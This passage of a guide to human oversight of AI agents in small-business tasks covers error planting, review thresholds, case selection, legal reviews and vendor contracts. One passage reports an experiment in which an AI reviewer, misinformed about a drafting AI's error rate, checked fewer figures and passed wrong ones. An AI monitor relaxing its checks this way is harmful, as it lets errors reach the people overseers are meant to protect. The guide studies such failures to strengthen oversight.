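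To plant an error, someone other than the reviewer puts a known mistake into a copy of a file, such as an income figure from the wrong year. The system must stop the altered file from having any real effect. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when. The ICO suggests a similar exercise, which it calls mystery shopping. The company should copy errors its agent has made, since invented ones tend to be too obvious. It should also plant some correct files that look odd, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything unusual would get a perfect score.

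A small company can plant only a few errors, which limits what it can learn from the test. If a reviewer catches seven of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 93%. The company can use a test this size to spot a reviewer who isn't reading the files, but not to rank two careful reviewers.

Reviewers also need to know how often the system is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked short briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so it doesn't show how a loan officer would behave, but it gives companies a reason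 to show reviewers the measured error rate instead of the vendor's advertised one.

### When a company can stop checking

Lijo also calculates when checking is no longer worth the time. Let κ be the average number of minutes needed to find an error when there is one, *R* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the minutes lost later if nobody finds it. Checking is worthwhile when the system's error rate is above κ / (*c* − *R*). If an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and ten hours to clean up later, the threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%.

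A company doesn't know its system's true error rate, so it has to estimate the rate from cases it has checked. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold, it needs to check roughly 3 divided by the threshold cases, or 352 in this example, and find no errors. A company that receives eight credit applications a week would need 44 weeks to do this, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then, which would restart the count. The checks must also be reliable, because a checker who misses half of all errors could certify a system that is wrong about twice as often as the company believes.

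The formula assumes that a checker's chance of finding an error grows regularly with time, and it measures only time, not the harm to an applicant who loses a job. But it shows why a good file matters. In Lijo's model, a checker who knows the error rate and balances her time sensibly lets errors through at exactly the threshold rate. A somewhat better AI system saves her time without reducing the errors she misses, whereas a file that halves the time needed to find an error roughly halves them.

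### Choosing which cases a person reads

A company that can't have someone read every file has to choose which ones to review, and in the UK that choice has legal consequences. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but in practice reviews only the green candidates and some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The selection methods below can help a company find errors, but they don't change the legal status of decisions that nobody properly reviews.

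A company can start from the system's known weaknesses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers and applies them to a hiring tool that transcribes recorded interviews, then scores them from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager therefore gets a warning when a transcript looks unreliable, and she can ignore the score and assess the interview herself. A technician monitors how scores for different groups change over time, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

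This method picks out applicants whom the tool has probably misjudged, whatever their score. Writing the roles down also exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. But the researchers wrote the example themselves and didn't test whether the arrangement catches errors. The example also lets each overseer decide when to act. An employer should set a threshold, such as the share of misheard words at which the manager must disregard the score.

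Another method, described in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026), looks for decisions that depend on a protected trait. It changes the sex, race and age in an applicant's record to those of the favoured group and scores the record again. If a rejected applicant would now pass, Barach counts that person as harmed. The test used census data and a model that Barach had trained, with an income above $50,000 standing in for success. Reviewing the 5% of the 14,653 decisions whose scores moved most would have found 55% of the harmed people, compared with about 6% for a random 5%.

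Reviewing the rest of the list is much less efficient, since a reviewer would have to read 34% of the decisions to find 80% of the harmed people. Sorting the list this way is also odd, because the test already identifies everyone who would pass with different entries. An employer could simply list those people, who account for 0.9% of the decisions, or about 130 files.

The more serious limit is that the test finds only the influence of traits that someone has chosen to vary. Barach's model used sex as an input, which few employers would allow. A real tool is more likely to penalise something associated with sex, such as a career break. Even after Barach reversed every flagged decision, women's selection rate was only 45% of men's, up from 8%. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign.

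A system can also defer a decision when it lacks enough evidence. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested a tool that assesses interview answers against three criteria and must quote the answer to support each assessment. It recommends an applicant only if it finds favorable evidence on all three, and recommends rejection if it finds unfavorable evidence on any. Otherwise it defers, so missing evidence isn't treated as unfavorable. For example, if an applicant never mentions how she handles complaints, the tool doesn't count that against her, and a recruiter can ask her about it.

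In the final test, Alsayed's tool decided 184 of 216 answers, and seven of those decisions (3.8%) differed from the reference judgement. A plain scoring system that left middling scores undecided had only three such differences, but it decided just 154 answers. Alsayed's tool also withheld a decision if it judged three wordings of the same answer differently. This check deferred 11 more answers, but the tool's judgement had matched the reference on ten of them, so the check mostly created extra work. A language model wrote all the answers and AI helped write the reference judgements, so the results don't show how the tool would treat real applicants.

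A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer should ask vendors both how often a system is right and how many cases it would pass to staff.

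All three methods work only for the kinds of error someone has anticipated, so a company should add a random sample to whichever it chooses, as German tax offices do.

### What a legal review adds

The lawyer should first find out what the agent will actually do. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* recommends mapping every automated decision and then testing whether the human involvement is meaningful in practice. To test this, the lawyer should watch a reviewer work for an hour, because a written policy won't show whether the reviewer opens the documents. The lawyer can also look for the factors that counted against a finding of solely automated processing in an Austrian judgment described by Shoosmiths. These included training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, records, and discussing the outcome with the person concerned.

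The map then shows which laws apply. This depends largely on where the affected people live and what the decision concerns, and under some laws on the employer's size. For example, a company in Texas that hires a remote worker in Colorado may have to follow Colorado's Act. The main federal employment discrimination statute covers employers with at least 15 employees, and the age discrimination statute covers those with at least 20. For use in the EU, the company should get the provider's written classification of the system and check that its own use matches the purpose the provider stated.

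A company also needs two notices, one for people before it uses the tool and another for those it decides against. The second must be specific to each case because, according to Slaughter and May, the ICO's draft guidance requires companies to tell people which specific aspects of their case influenced the outcome. The agent has to store those aspects when it makes a decision, or nobody will be able to write the notice later.

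Significant automated decisions will very likely require a data protection impact assessment in the UK, according to Shoosmiths, and generally require one in the EU too. The assessment describes the processing and why it is necessary, the risks to people, and the measures to address those risks. It is most useful if it contains figures that someone can later check, which a statement such as "staff will monitor accuracy" does not provide. The ICO wants organisations to record a target accuracy rate, the error they will tolerate and how they will sample cases.

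The vendor contract has to secure whatever the company needs to meet these duties. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), which Shoosmiths quotes, the maker of facial recognition software wouldn't release details that would have allowed testing for bias. The Court of Appeal found the secrecy understandable but held that it didn't let the police meet their own equality duty. Private companies don't have that particular duty, but an employer would have similar trouble defending a hiring tool that it couldn't test. The contract should therefore give the company:

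- the reasons behind each output, in a form it can pass on;
- access for testing;
- notice before the vendor changes the model;
- copies of the logs, including after the contract ends;
- help with complaints and requests for review.

How long to keep records depends on the task. US employers must generally keep job applications for one year under federal rules and four under California's. The IRS tells employers to keep employment tax records for at least four years. In the EU and UK, data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days by default, the company may lose its only evidence before anyone complains.

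### When to repeat the review

The company should repeat the legal review when it changes what the agent does, where it operates or what data it uses, and when the vendor replaces the model. A new model can behave differently on the same files even if the interface looks the same. The company should also repeat the review after a serious complaint or when the error rate exceeds the recorded tolerance. Otherwise, a yearly review is reasonable, with extra reviews when the law changes. For many companies, the dates for these extra reviews include 1 January 2027 for Colorado, 2 December 2027 for the EU's high-risk rules, and the day the ICO publishes its final guidance.

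Results need more frequent checks. The ICO expects monthly bias reviews of automated recruitment, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. A company that hires six people a year won't have enough data for a monthly comparison, so it would do better to read every rejection.

Someone should also practise switching the agent off. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends timing such drills, and the ICO suggests a fallback for when reviewers lose confidence in the system. An office can check whether its staff still know how to do the job by working without the agent for one day every six months.

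### Five tasks in a forty-person company

A building-supplies wholesaler in Denver has forty employees. Its president owns the company, and a finance manager, a bookkeeper, an office manager and a warehouse manager share the approvals. The amounts and times below are invented.

| Task | What the agent does | Who approves | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting enquiries | Moves each email to a department; can't close or delete any | Nobody approves the labels; each department reads its queue | Every working day; the office manager also checks 20 "general" emails a week | The original email |
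| Payroll tax filing | Fills in the quarterly federal return from the payroll records | The bookkeeper checks it and the president signs | A week before the deadline | Payroll records, the staff list and the bank's confirmation of tax deposits |
| Customer credit terms | Collects references and credit reports; proposes a limit | The finance manager up to $25,000; the president above that | Before the company offers or refuses terms | The reports, references and payment history, then the proposal |
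| Supplier payments | Pays matched invoices to known accounts within a monthly budget; holds the rest | The finance manager sets the budget; for exceptions, the bookkeeper prepares and the finance manager releases | Before any exception leaves the bank | Invoice, order, delivery note and, for new bank details, a call to the number on file |
| Job applications | Gathers the documents and flags missing licences; doesn't score or reject | The warehouse manager, after training | Before any rejection goes out | The full application |

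The payroll return shows why the approver needs her own estimate. The company pays about $600,000 in wages a quarter. The employer's and employees' shares of Social Security and Medicare taxes total 15.3% of most wages, so the president expects about $91,800 before she opens the draft. The draft shows $82,620 because the agent missed a second payroll file for four new warehouse workers, who earned $60,000 altogether. The figures in the draft are consistent with one another, so a president who read only the return would have signed it.

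She should also look at the bank's confirmation that the company has paid the tax, and not rely on an agent's message that the deposit "has been scheduled". Someone responsible for paying over tax withheld from wages who wilfully fails to do so can owe the full amount personally.

Federal rules are lighter for credit between businesses than for consumer loans. The company must tell a customer within a reasonable time that it has refused her credit, but it must give written reasons only if she asks for them in writing within 60 days. The finance manager should still record the reasons at once, because he won't remember them two months later. The lawyer should check whether Colorado's Act covers a builder who trades under her own name, since she is an individual as well as a business.

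For hiring, the simplest and safest arrangement is for the warehouse manager to read every application. A vacancy attracts about 120 applications, which take ten hours to read at five minutes each. With six vacancies a year, that is 60 hours, which is hardly enough to justify buying a scoring tool, testing it, explaining it and reviewing its rejections. The agent can still save time by gathering documents and scheduling interviews. The company should tell applicants that it uses the agent, because a flag for a missing licence might influence a decision enough for Colorado's Act to apply.

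The whole arrangement takes about five hours a week. Eight credit applications at 20 minutes each take two hours and 40 minutes, four unusual payments take 40 minutes, and checking the "general" emails takes 20 minutes. Averaged over the year, the payroll return adds about ten minutes a week and the job applications add about 70 minutes.

The weak point in a company this small is the independence of its checks. When the finance manager is on holiday, the president can release payments, but the bookkeeper must never release one she prepared. Nobody inside the company is well placed to check the president. Once a year, an outside accountant could re-decide a sample of 20 credit files and payments without seeing what the agent or the approver had concluded.

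The design would need changes in Leeds or Dublin, where employers report payroll taxes on or before each payday instead of quarterly. The company would have to fit the check into every pay run and name a deputy for each run. If the Dublin office later let the agent rank applicants, the system would probably become high-risk under the AI Act, and the company would need a new legal review before turning on the ranking.
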